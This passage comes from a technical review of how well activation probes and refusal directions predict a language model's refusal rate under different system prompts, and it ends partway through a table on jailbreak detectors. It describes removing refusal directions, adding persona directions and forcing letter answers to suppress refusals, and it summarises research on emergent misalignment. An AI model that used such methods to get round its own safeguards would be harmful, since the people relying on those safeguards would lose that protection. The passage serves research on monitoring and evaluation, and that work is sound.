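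The direction also carried over from one safety prompt to another. When the researchers fitted it with a single prompt and used it to tune a different one, harmful answers fell from 18.3% to 4.1%. Fitting with all three prompts lowered them to 2.3%. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for auditors, since nobody checked whether the regression's outputs matched the refusal rate under a system prompt left out of the fit.

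A string match identified refusals of harmless questions, while for harmful questions any reply that the classifier LlamaGuard rated safe counted as a refusal. This is also a weakness, because the regression could not separate differences between the two labeling methods from differences between harmful and harmless questions.

### Why a harmfulness score is not enough

Suppose a model refuses when a request's harmfulness u(x) is high compared with a threshold c(s) that the system prompt sets:

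p(x,s) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(u(x) − c(s)))

The constant a controls how sharply refusals rise around the threshold. Suppose a is 1.5 and the garden centre's four requests have harmfulness values of 0.2, 0.7, 2.2 and 5.2. With a threshold of 2.7, the refusal rate is 34%. A stricter system prompt that lowers the threshold to 1.2 raises the rate to 58%. The harmfulness values are the same in both cases, so a score that measures only u(x) would predict no change.

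Such a score could perform very well in a test with one fixed system prompt, because harmful requests get more refusals. It would also rank requests correctly under the stricter prompt. But it contains no information about c(s), and Zheng's safety prompts and Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts mainly changed c(s). The choice of labels, token position and layer affects whether a score reflects the threshold or only the harmfulness.

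### Labels

Arditi and colleagues labelled requests by source. Their fitting set had 128 harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and their validation set had 32 of each. This labelling requires no sampled replies or judge, and it works well if the model refuses nearly all the harmful instructions and answers nearly all the harmless ones.

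Many models don't refuse exactly the harmful prompts. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, given 11,000 prompts, failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful ones and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. Refusals made up 32.0% of all replies, which implies that about half the prompts were harmful. Using harmfulness as a stand-in for refusal would therefore have mislabelled about one prompt in five.

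Harmfulness labels are a worse problem for predicting the effect of a system prompt, because a request keeps the same label under every system prompt. The fitting data therefore never include a case where changing only the system prompt changes the label. Observed refusals do provide such cases. If the garden centre's model answers the slug pellet question under the old prompt but refuses it under the stricter one, the two activations have different labels and differ only because of the system prompt.

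Several studies have fitted directions or probes to observed refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* takes the difference in mean activations between prompts that a model refused and prompts that it did not. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) fitted a probe to 5,234 replies, 2,728 of which a language model judged to be refusals. The requests came from seven datasets that included jailbreaks, ordinary chat and harmless questions that models tend to refuse.

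Observed labels take more work to collect, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the probe. Refusals can also be scarce, because a model that refuses 1% of harmless questions yields only ten refusals per thousand. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used only prompts that consistently led to refusal or consistently led to compliance. This gives a cleaner direction but discards borderline requests, where a system prompt is most likely to change the chance of refusal. A probe meant to estimate rates should keep those requests and use fractional labels.

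A probe trained on either kind of label can pick up differences in wording. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The probes were nearly perfect from the first layer, before the model had done much processing. The researchers suspect that the probes were detecting the different vocabulary and sources of the two groups. Matched questions like Zheng's remove much of this problem, and pairing the same requests with several system prompts removes it when comparing those prompts.

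### Token position

Activations can contain information about the whole request at the request's last token or at the chat template tokens after it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether activations at these two positions contain the same information in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Most requests can't answer this question, because the harmful ones are also the refused ones. The researchers therefore looked at the exceptions. At each layer and position they computed two centres, the mean activation μ_RH of refused harmful requests and the mean activation μ_AH of answered harmless requests. They then scored harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused:

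s(h) = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH)

A positive score means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, answered harmful requests mostly had positive scores and refused harmless requests mostly had negative ones, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the template, the signs were reversed, so the activations grouped by refusal. In Llama 2, the reversal appeared only in the later layers.

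Removing the template tokens that follow the request also reduced refusals of harmful instructions:

| Model | Refusal rate with the tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

This fits the idea that much of the computation behind a refusal happens at the template tokens. However, removing those tokens also gives the model an unfamiliar format, which could itself weaken refusals.

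Zhao and colleagues' most convincing evidence comes from changing the activations. They took harmless instructions and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the request, started to flip the answers from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction, computed at the end of the template, generally left them at "No". On Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. By comparison, refused instructions had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and answered ones −0.14. They also used the harmfulness score to build a detector of harmful requests, which is a different task from estimating refusals.

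Later studies found the same separation in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and that the same general structure appeared in five model families.

It is less certain what readings at the earlier position, the last token of the instruction, measure. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harmfulness directions at that position in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the projections depended mainly on which token the instruction ended with. The last template token is the same for every request, so readings there can't have this problem.

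The end of the template is the better starting point for estimating refusals, but the best token within the template varies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the last token for Qwen3 8B and the fifth from last for Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor can try every token in the template, since one run of the model produces all the activations.

In reasoning models, refusals also depend on the chain of thought that the model writes before replying. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 1,946 prompts, generated five chains of thought for each, and sampled five replies from each chain. In all four models they tested, replies to a prompt varied much less when they came from the same chain. On some prompts, one chain always led to refusals and another always led to full answers.

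In one of these models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 8B, the first sentence sometimes determined whether the model refused. For a request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 continuations of an opening that described someone asking it how to do it. It almost always complied after an almost identical opening in which it described itself as trying to work out how someone might do it.

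An activation at the end of the prompt is computed before the model generates its chain of thought. The probe in *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* instead uses the token that marks the end of the reasoning, where it classified 89% of test replies correctly. But the model has to generate the whole chain of thought first, so this probe saves much less computation than one that reads only the prompt.

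### Layer

How researchers choose the layer depends on what they want the direction for. Arditi and colleagues wanted to control refusals. They computed a direction at every layer and template token, giving 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens. They then tested how well removing each one stopped refusals and adding it caused them, while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

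In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) replaced the check on the model's output with a comparison of activations. They removed each candidate direction from the activations for harmful prompts and added it to those for harmless ones, then measured how closely the altered activations resembled the other group's normal ones. They compared activations only in the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most. This method doesn't rely on set refusal phrases, but the researchers tested it only without system prompts, and it again targets the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

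Maskey and colleagues chose the layer with the largest gap between the average projections of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap peaked at layers 11 and 17. Choosing by the raw gap favours layers with large activations, so it makes sense to divide the gap by the spread of the projections.

A layer that works well for controlling refusal may work poorly for predicting it. On Llama 3 8B, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* added directions at layer 16 but removed a direction taken from layer 12. An auditor who wants a refusal rate should choose the layer with the lowest prediction error on system prompts left out of the fit, then test that choice on a new system prompt. The second test is needed because the best of 160 candidates on a small validation set will look more accurate than it is.

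*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) gives a reason to include late layers in that search. Zhong and Li computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under contrasting system prompts. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B at layer 20 cut refusals of harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not bring refusals back, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. The two directions were nearly at right angles (cosine −0.18), so they were not simply cancelling each other.

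A probe at layer 14 would have missed this collapse in refusals, partly because the experiment altered the model at layer 20, which can't affect earlier layers. A real system prompt would instead affect activations from the start. Zhong and Li also classed 56% of the altered model's replies as degenerate, so much of the fall in refusals came from a loss of coherence. The experiment shows that late layers can override an earlier refusal signal, but it doesn't measure how often system prompts cause this.

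Zheng and colleagues used the last layer, which has the advantage of being closest to the output. An auditor can also skip the probe and compute the probability that the reply begins with a typical refusal phrase. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* used "I can't", which accounted for about 88% of Llama 3.2 3B's refusals. This method would fail if a new system prompt told the model to decline in different words.

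### One direction or several

The idea of a single refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They changed activations in two ways:

removal: h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

addition: h′ = h + r

Removing the direction sets the activation's projection onto it to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1, 4) becomes (−1.28, 0.96). The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined to answer on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

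So one direction is enough to switch refusals on or off, but one of the study's results suggests that the projection onto it may not reflect everything that raises or lowers the refusal rate. With the direction removed and no system prompt, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. When its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, was added, it complied with only 22.6%. In this model the system prompt probably worked partly through something other than that direction. Qwen 7B showed no such effect, complying with 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with one.

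A later study by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), summarized in *Minionese* (2026), found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe, incomplete and impossible requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar effect on style in the same model. Adding a direction computed from harmful requests raised the frequency of content-safety words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens in responses to prompts about the model itself.

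Removing a direction gave a different result from adding one. In the study that identified the 11 directions, removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible and similar requests. This matters more for prediction than the similar effects of adding directions, because the model could refuse for another reason even when the projection onto the safety direction is low.

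*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a probe for one kind of refusal works on another. The study used 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that the model should refuse because it can't know the answer, one that it should refuse as unsafe, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Probes fitted to safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. Probes fitted to knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. So a high cosine similarity between two directions doesn't guarantee that a probe fitted to one kind of refusal will work on the other.

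Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may be the hardest to capture with a single direction. Maskey and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The activations of wrongly refused requests lay close to those of answered requests for the same task, and the shift between them varied by task. The average shift had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests.

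This seems to conflict with Zhao's finding that refused harmless requests group with refused harmful ones at the end of the template. Both can be true if most of the distance between activations comes from the task and only a small part comes from refusal. Zhao's test used direct questions, which differ little in task. A garden centre whose customers ask for translations, summaries and product advice is closer to Maskey's case.

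A logistic probe also has only one set of weights, but it can combine several directions if the fitting set contains the kinds of refusal they correspond to. An auditor should therefore choose the fitting set based on what the system prompt restricts. If the prompt forbids an airline's assistant from discussing the weather, the fitting set needs refusals of harmless off-topic questions, which a set of dangerous requests and everyday instructions is unlikely to contain.

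## How closely activation scores track sampled behaviour

Reported agreement between activation scores and behaviour ranges from almost none to 99%, largely because researchers have compared different things. Some checked whether a probe classified single requests correctly, and others checked whether a score ranked system prompts in the right order. Some used labels that did not come from replies. To predict R(s) for a new system prompt, an auditor needs a score that agrees, across system prompts, with the refusals counted in sampled replies.

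### Agreement on single requests

The highest figures come from labels based on the type of request. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) trained a logistic probe on the activation at the last prompt token in every layer of three models. The best probes in the first half of the layers correctly classified 99.3% of test prompts in Llama 3.2 3B, 99.2% in Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and 99.5% in Qwen3.6 27B.

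These probes predicted whether a prompt was in a class the researchers called refusable. The researchers took refusable prompts from five collections of harmful questions and the others from Alpaca, and dropped harmful prompts that did not cause refusals. Another language model then wrote new harmful prompts in the style of harmless ones, and the reverse, so that a probe could not rely on style alone. The researchers kept very similar prompts in the same split. This is a careful test of whether a probe can recognize a harmful request, but all three models shared one set of labels. As Collu and colleagues point out, one model may answer a prompt that another refuses.

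The difference matters for the smallest of the three models, Llama 3.2 3B. On the prompts in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, even a perfect detector of harmful requests would have mispredicted that model's behaviour about one time in five.

The probes were right on 88% to 89% of prompts after the first layer, where they probably relied on vocabulary and subject matter. Collu and colleagues picked the best layer using the test prompts, but this hardly affects the result, because accuracy in Llama stayed between 98.3% and 99.3% from layer 10 onwards.

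Agreement was lower when the labels came from the model's own replies. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model judged QwQ-32B's reply to each prompt, and the probe matched 89.2% of those judgments. Always guessing "refusal" would have matched about 52%. Random sampling, rather than probe error, may explain some of the remaining 11%, since a single reply is a noisy measure of p(x,s). But the test was fairly easy, because the prompts mixed ordinary chat with openly harmful requests, and a random split placed prompts from the same datasets in both the training and the test set. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the probe would perform on unfamiliar datasets.

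Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, made the task harder by comparing only harmful requests. With the opening words of every reply fixed, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Kwon used the AUC to measure how well various scores separated the two groups. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random refused request above a random answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

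| Score | What it separates | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness probe | Harmful from harmless requests | 0.996 |
| Harmfulness probe | Refused from answered harmful requests | 0.63–0.72, depending on the layer |
| Difference in means, refused minus answered | Refused from answered harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Best single direction | Refused from answered harmful requests | 0.73 |
| Full linear probe | Refused from answered harmful requests | about 0.85 |

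One detector identified harmful requests almost perfectly but was poor at predicting which of them the model would refuse. The full probe predicted refusals better than any single direction did, which supports fitting a probe to observed refusals. The probe was probably not relying on request length or alarming keywords, because neither predicted refusals better than chance.

The best single direction's AUC of 0.73 is probably too high for a reading taken before the reply, because Kwon searched every layer and the first four tokens of the reply, then reported the best result. It also has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, since there were only 70 requests. The full probe's advantage of 0.12 has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.33. At 7 billion parameters, the best single direction reached 0.85 and the full probe 0.94, so agreement may be better in larger models. In SmolLM2, a model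 from another family, the full probe had no advantage.

For the garden centre, it is easy to tell a question about poisoning a dog from one about slugs. A new system prompt mostly changes how the model responds to borderline requests, and scores that work almost perfectly on the easy comparison may work much less well on those requests.

### Agreement across system prompts

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026; a different Kwon) tested whether activations can rank whole system prompts, although the behaviours they measured were not refusals. They studied models with bad behaviour that usually stays hidden. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting reduces this effect by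 adding a system prompt during training that openly asks for the bad behaviour, then removing it afterwards. The model then mostly behaves normally, but some other system prompts can bring the bad behaviour back.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and 14B separately on each of five datasets of bad advice, using the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then tested each fine-tuned model with 18 system prompts, including an empty prompt, professional roles, a request for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and instructions to give bad advice. In the 7B models, 1.2% of replies were misaligned under the empty prompt and 48.1% under the training prompt.

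For each system prompt s, they computed an activation score without generating a reply:

score(s) = average over questions q of cos(h(q,s), μ)

Here h(q,s) is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and μ is the average activation at that position across the training examples, with the malicious system prompt included. A system prompt scores highly if it puts the model in a state similar to its state during training.

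The researchers measured behaviour by asking eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and sampling 50 replies to each. A language model judged whether each reply was coherent and misaligned. The scores used none of these questions, so a score and a rate could not agree merely because the same question had raised both.

The second experiment used the same approach on a more trivial behaviour. The researchers trained models on answers written in capital letters and in a language other than English, under a system prompt saying that the model always capitalizes its responses. They then tested 20 system prompts with 400 questions and one reply to each. They counted a reply as capitalized if it had at least five tokens made of letters and at least 80% of them were in capitals. They again computed the activation scores from separate questions.

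They compared the activation score with a text score, the similarity between each system prompt and the training prompt according to a separate embedding model. These are the average rank correlations with sampled behaviour, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship:

| Behaviour and model | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
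| Misalignment, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The wording of a system prompt can be misleading about whether the model will write in capital letters. "Do not write in uppercase" is about the same subject as the training prompt but asks for the opposite. "Write like a royal herald" doesn't mention capitals but could easily lead the model to use them. The activation score ranked such prompts much better, presumably because it depends on how the model has processed the instruction.

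Kwon and colleagues write that they chose the layer with the highest observed rank correlation, but they also describe the comparison of layers as using held-out system prompts. They don't say whether the final correlations come from prompts that weren't used to choose the layer. If the same prompts were used for both, the correlations are somewhat too high. Luck alone can't explain them, though. With 18 prompts and no real relationship, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the best of 28 independent layers would typically reach about 0.5, well short of 0.89. The choice of layer could still have widened the gap between the activation score and the text score, which involved no such choice.

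Both sets of system prompts include the training prompt, which will almost certainly score highly and bring back the behaviour. It would be easy to check the results without it. Many of the other prompts were chosen to be very different from one another, so they are easier to rank than several drafts of the same customer service prompt would be.

The results are encouraging because the researchers compared system prompts, used sampled replies and kept the two sets of questions separate. But refusal differs from these planted habits. Fine-tuning had tied each habit to one known system prompt, which gave the researchers a reference point. A model learns to refuse from many kinds of training examples, so an auditor would have to find another reference, perhaps the activations under a very strict system prompt. The high rank correlations don't show how well that would work. They also measure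 only order, so they would be just as high if every predicted rate were wrong by a factor of three.

Chen and colleagues compared a refusal probe with refusals under different instructions, though less precisely. They gave QwQ-32B harmful questions and varied its role in a research agent, such as planner or writing assistant. Without a role, 9.9% of replies contained no refusal phrase. This share rose to 13–22% with one of five role prompts, and to 51–76% when the model received a task belonging to the role instead of the original question. The activations followed the same order, shifting slightly away from the refusal side of the probe's boundary with a role prompt and crossing the boundary with a task.

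This comparison covers the relevant behaviour, but Chen and colleagues showed the agreement only in plots, without a correlation. Three of the five role prompts had the same rate, 13%, which left little to rank. The largest change came from replacing the question with a task, so the request changed along with the role.

### Scores compared with the instructions

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a tool that shows people what personality their system prompt will give a chatbot before they talk to it. The tool covers eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. For each trait, the researchers collected replies from Llama 3.2 3B under system prompts asking for the trait and under others asking for its opposite. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply and subtracted one group's mean from the other's. To score a new system prompt,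 they projected the activation at its last token onto the resulting direction.

The scores were checked on 25 system prompts per trait, which another language model wrote, five at each of five requested levels. The R² between requested level and score, which is the share of variation that a straight line explains, was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

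These figures show that the activations reflect what a system prompt asks for, but not that the model does it. If a system prompt asks for level 5 toxicity and the model politely declines, a high score matches the request but not the replies. The low figure for hallucination is also hard to interpret, because a model may invent facts whatever its system prompt asks for. The researchers chose the layer using the same 25 prompts per trait, so even the agreement with the instructions may be slightly overstated.

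A user study by Karny and colleagues had the same problem. Eighty participants designed a chatbot and predicted its traits, and the researchers concluded that the participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analyzed. But the study compared the predictions with activation scores, not with the chatbots' replies, so when a participant and a score disagreed, either could have been wrong.

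The researchers also noticed that shorter system prompts got larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and that scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. An auditor should check for similar effects in a refusal score, since a company may lengthen its system prompt without making it stricter. The auditor could rewrite one prompt at several lengths and sample replies to each version to see whether the score changes when the refusal rate doesn't.

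The position of the reading also differs. At the end of the system prompt, the model has not yet seen a request, so a single reading has to stand for every request. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models take on characters, instead averaged the activations over all the tokens of each reply. It asked 240 questions under five system prompts for each of 275 roles. These readings come from replies the model has already written, so their agreement with behaviour is not evidence for a method that reads activations before the reply begins.

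### Pooled and matched comparisons

A score can agree well with behaviour over a mixed collection of prompts and still be useless for comparing system prompts. The earlier example in which a stricter system prompt lowered the garden centre's threshold for refusing shows how:

| Harmfulness score | Chance of refusal, old prompt | Chance of refusal, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 18% |
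| 0.7 | 5% | 32% |
| 2.2 | 32% | 82% |
| 5.2 | 98% | 100% |

Across all eight combinations of request and system prompt, the correlation between the harmfulness score and the chance of refusal is 0.91. The system prompt doesn't affect the score, so the whole correlation comes from differences between requests. Pooled results for a probe have the same weakness if the test set varies more between requests than between system prompts.

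Walsh and Barkett's study of gambling decisions, *Representation Without Control* (2026), shows how a pooled association can disappear in real data. They asked Gemma 3 4B to read descriptions of earlier gains and losses, then choose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a preferred level of risk from 1 to 5. Each description had one version in which the gain or loss was final and another in which it was still open, like a falling share that the investor has not sold. People take different risks in these two situations, and the study tested whether the model did too.

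A direction in the activations, computed as the difference in means from 756 matched pairs, distinguished the two versions. The final version had the higher projection onto this direction in 91% of new pairs of the same kind, and in 81% of the pairs that asked for a bet.

Across all those prompts, a projection one standard deviation higher went with a bet 84 francs larger, a difference far too large to be chance. After the researchers controlled for the subject, the amount of money, the source of the prompt and other features, the difference fell to 5 francs, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.776). Within each pair, the difference in projection between the two versions had a correlation of 0.07 with the difference in bets and 0.001 with the difference in preferred risk, so the link in the pooled data had come from the mix of prompts.

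Walsh and Barkett fitted their direction to what the text described rather than to the bets, so a probe fitted to the bets might have done better. Their method is closer to predicting refusals with a harmfulness direction than with a probe trained on refusals. Their result also comes from one layer of one small model.

A correlation between differences leaves out the average difference, which is what an auditor usually wants. Suppose a stricter system prompt raises the score by about 1 and the chance of refusal by about 10 percentage points on every request, with unrelated random variation in both. The correlation between the two changes across requests would be near zero, but the average score would still identify the stricter prompt. An auditor should therefore compare the average change in score with the change in refusal rate over many pairs of system prompts, to test whether the score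 predicts R(s). The auditor should also compare the changes request by request, to test whether the score identifies which requests the new prompt affects.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* gives an example where the average did move in the right direction. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B the same questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security in two formats, with only small changes of wording. In the open format, they asked for an accurate answer in the system prompt and sampled ten replies to each question. In the multiple-choice format, they listed four options in the request and told the model in the system prompt to output only a letter.

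The model almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, even on questions it refused more than half the time in the open format. On those questions, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format and about 0.035 in the multiple-choice format. For harmless questions, it was about 0.03. Within the open format, the average cosine was lowest for questions the model never refused, higher for those it refused up to five times in ten, and highest for those it refused more often.

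This is better evidence than a pooled correlation, because the subject matter stayed the same while the refusal rate changed. But it covers only two formats, and a score unrelated to refusal would have moved in the right direction half the time. In Qwen3 8B, the difference was much weaker, and only 67 questions had been refused at all. The formats also differed in both the system prompt and the request.

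A further test on Llama separated some of these changes by measuring the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual start of this model's refusals. For multiple-choice questions that the model often refused in the open format, the probability was about 0.5 without the instruction to give only a letter and about 0.05 with it. Whether that instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message made no measurable difference. When the prompt said that the question was multiple choice but gave no instruction about the answer's format, the probability was between 0.34 and 0.52.

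The probability that a reply begins with "I" may itself be a useful activation estimate of the refusal rate, and it needs no probe. In the open format, 99.5% of Llama's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. About 10.1% of all replies were refusals, so 11.6% of replies began with "I", which is close to the refusal rate. However, the match depends on how the model words its replies, so a system prompt that changes their openings would break it.

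The cosine could not be read directly as a refusal rate. Questions that the model refused at least 60% of the time scored 0.11 to 0.12, while a reference set of openly harmful prompts scored 0.34. Linear interpolation between the harmless score (0% refusal) and the harmful score (100%) would have given those questions a refusal rate of about 27%. The cosine ranked the questions correctly, but it would have needed calibration on similar questions to estimate their refusal rates.

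### High correlations from extreme prompts

A correlation also depends on how different the system prompts are from one another. Suppose the garden centre tests an activation estimate on four realistic drafts and three extreme system prompts, with these invented results:

| System prompt | True refusal rate | Activation estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0% | 2% |
| Draft A | 4% | 9% |
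| Draft B | 6% | 5% |
| Draft C | 8% | 11% |
| Draft D | 10% | 7% |
| Refuse when in doubt | 60% | 52% |
| Refuse nearly everything | 95% | 90% |

The ordinary correlation over all seven prompts is above 0.99, and the rank correlation is 0.82. Among the four drafts, both are exactly zero, so using the estimates to choose between drafts is no better than picking at random. The garden centre needed help with the drafts, since it already knew that a prompt telling the model to refuse nearly everything would produce many refusals.

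Statisticians call this range restriction. If an estimate has the right scale and its errors are unrelated to the true rates, its correlation with them is:

correlation = spread of true rates / √(spread of true rates² + spread of errors²)

If an estimate's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, its correlation with the true refusal rates is 0.99 when those rates have a standard deviation of 35 points and 0.45 when their standard deviation is 2 points. The estimate is equally accurate in both cases. A correlation from one collection of system prompts therefore can't be assumed to hold for another with a narrower range of refusal rates.

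Real system prompts can produce very similar refusal rates. The rates for Gupta and Tanwisuth's vague, explicit and fallback instructions were within 3 points of one another. In Weidener and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a score that only detected the instruction to refuse when in doubt would have correlated almost perfectly with Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rates.

Errors in the sampled estimates also lower the correlation. If the true rates of several drafts have a standard deviation of 2 points and each sampled estimate has a standard error of 2 points, even a perfect activation estimate would correlate at only about 0.7 with the sampled estimates. A low correlation among similar drafts may therefore mean that the auditor has sampled too few replies to judge the score. Using the same requests for every draft reduces this problem.

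For these reasons, anyone testing an activation estimate should report the typical error in percentage points as well as the correlation. In the garden centre's example, the estimates for the four drafts are off by 3 points on average. An error of that size is small enough to notice that a rate has jumped to 60%, but too large to choose between 4% and 6%. Results for ordinary system prompts should also be reported separately from those for extreme ones.

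### Models that reason before answering

For a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the chance of refusal is an average over all the chains of thought the model might write:

p(x,s) = average over chains c of p(refusal | x, s, c)

A probe at the end of the prompt has to estimate this average before the model has worked through the request. If some lines of reasoning lead to a refusal and others to an answer, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found for some prompts, the information the probe needs may not yet be available in a simple linear form.

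A probe can be accurate on category labels without predicting whether the model will refuse. Qwen3.6 27B, the largest model in Collu and colleagues' study, writes reasoning before its answer, and the probe at the end of the prompt still reached 99.5% accuracy. But its labels depended on the type of request, so its accuracy would have been the same if the model had decided while reasoning to refuse half of the harmless requests.

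Chen and colleagues' 89% doesn't settle the question either, because their probe reads the end of the reasoning. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* turned reasoning off in Qwen3 8B, so its results don't settle it.

Reading the activations after the reasoning ends takes extra computation, and the reading then depends on the one chain of thought that the model happened to write. Suppose 30% of the chains for a request lead to certain refusal and the rest to a certain answer. A perfect probe at the end of the prompt would return 0.30, but one at the end of the reasoning would return 1 for 30% of the chains and 0 for the rest, so each reading would be as noisy as a single sampled reply. The auditor would need several chains to estimate p(x,s) for that request, and would save only the computation for the final answers, which are often shorter than the reasoning.

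If the chain of thought only partly determines the outcome, a late reading is less noisy than a reply. Suppose half the chains give a 20% chance of refusal and the other half 40%. A perfect late reading would have a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 46 points for a single reply. The benefit of a late reading therefore depends on how strongly the chain of thought determines the outcome. An auditor can measure this by sampling several chains for each request and several replies from each chain.

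## What activation-based jailbreak detectors do and do not show

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse. Researchers have built detectors that identify jailbreaks from a model's activations, and some catch more than 95% of the attacks in their tests. Many of them, like refusal probes, take their readings before the model starts to reply. The share of requests they flag can still be a poor estimate of the refusal rate, off by tens of percentage points, because a detector classifies the prompt, whereas the refusal rate describes the model's replies.

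*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) defines the detector's task as deciding, from a single run of the model, whether a prompt is a benign instruction or a jailbreak attempt. This definition does not depend on the model's reply. *TERM* (2026), a jailbreak defence that monitors activity inside the model, cautions that its positive labels mark prompts taken from attacks, whether or not the replies were harmful, and that its alert rates should not be read as rates of unnecessary refusal.

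Developers want activation-based jailbreak detectors as a second line of defence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes can often detect problems earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read text. A detector is most useful when it flags a request that the model should refuse but is about to answer, and in those cases it would be wrong to read the flag as a prediction that the model will refuse.

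### Flags and refusals

Every request falls into one of four groups:

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector flags it** | The flag matches the refusal | A success for the detector if the request is harmful, but an error in the refusal estimate |
| **The detector does not flag it** | A success for the detector if the request is harmless, but an error in the refusal estimate | The missing flag matches the answer |

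If someone uses the share of flagged requests as a refusal rate, the error depends only on the two groups where flag and reply disagree:

flag rate − refusal rate = share flagged and answered − share unflagged and refused

Suppose the garden centre tests its assistant on 400 harmful and 600 harmless requests. A detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, a total of 380 + 30 = 410 flags, or 41% of all requests. Under the current system prompt, the model refuses 360 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones, or 39% of all requests. The detector's flag rate seems to be an excellent estimate of the refusal rate.

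The garden centre then adds a line telling the assistant to trust customers who say they work in pest control. The model now refuses only 120 harmful requests and 12 harmless ones. If the detector still flags the same requests, the counts might be:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
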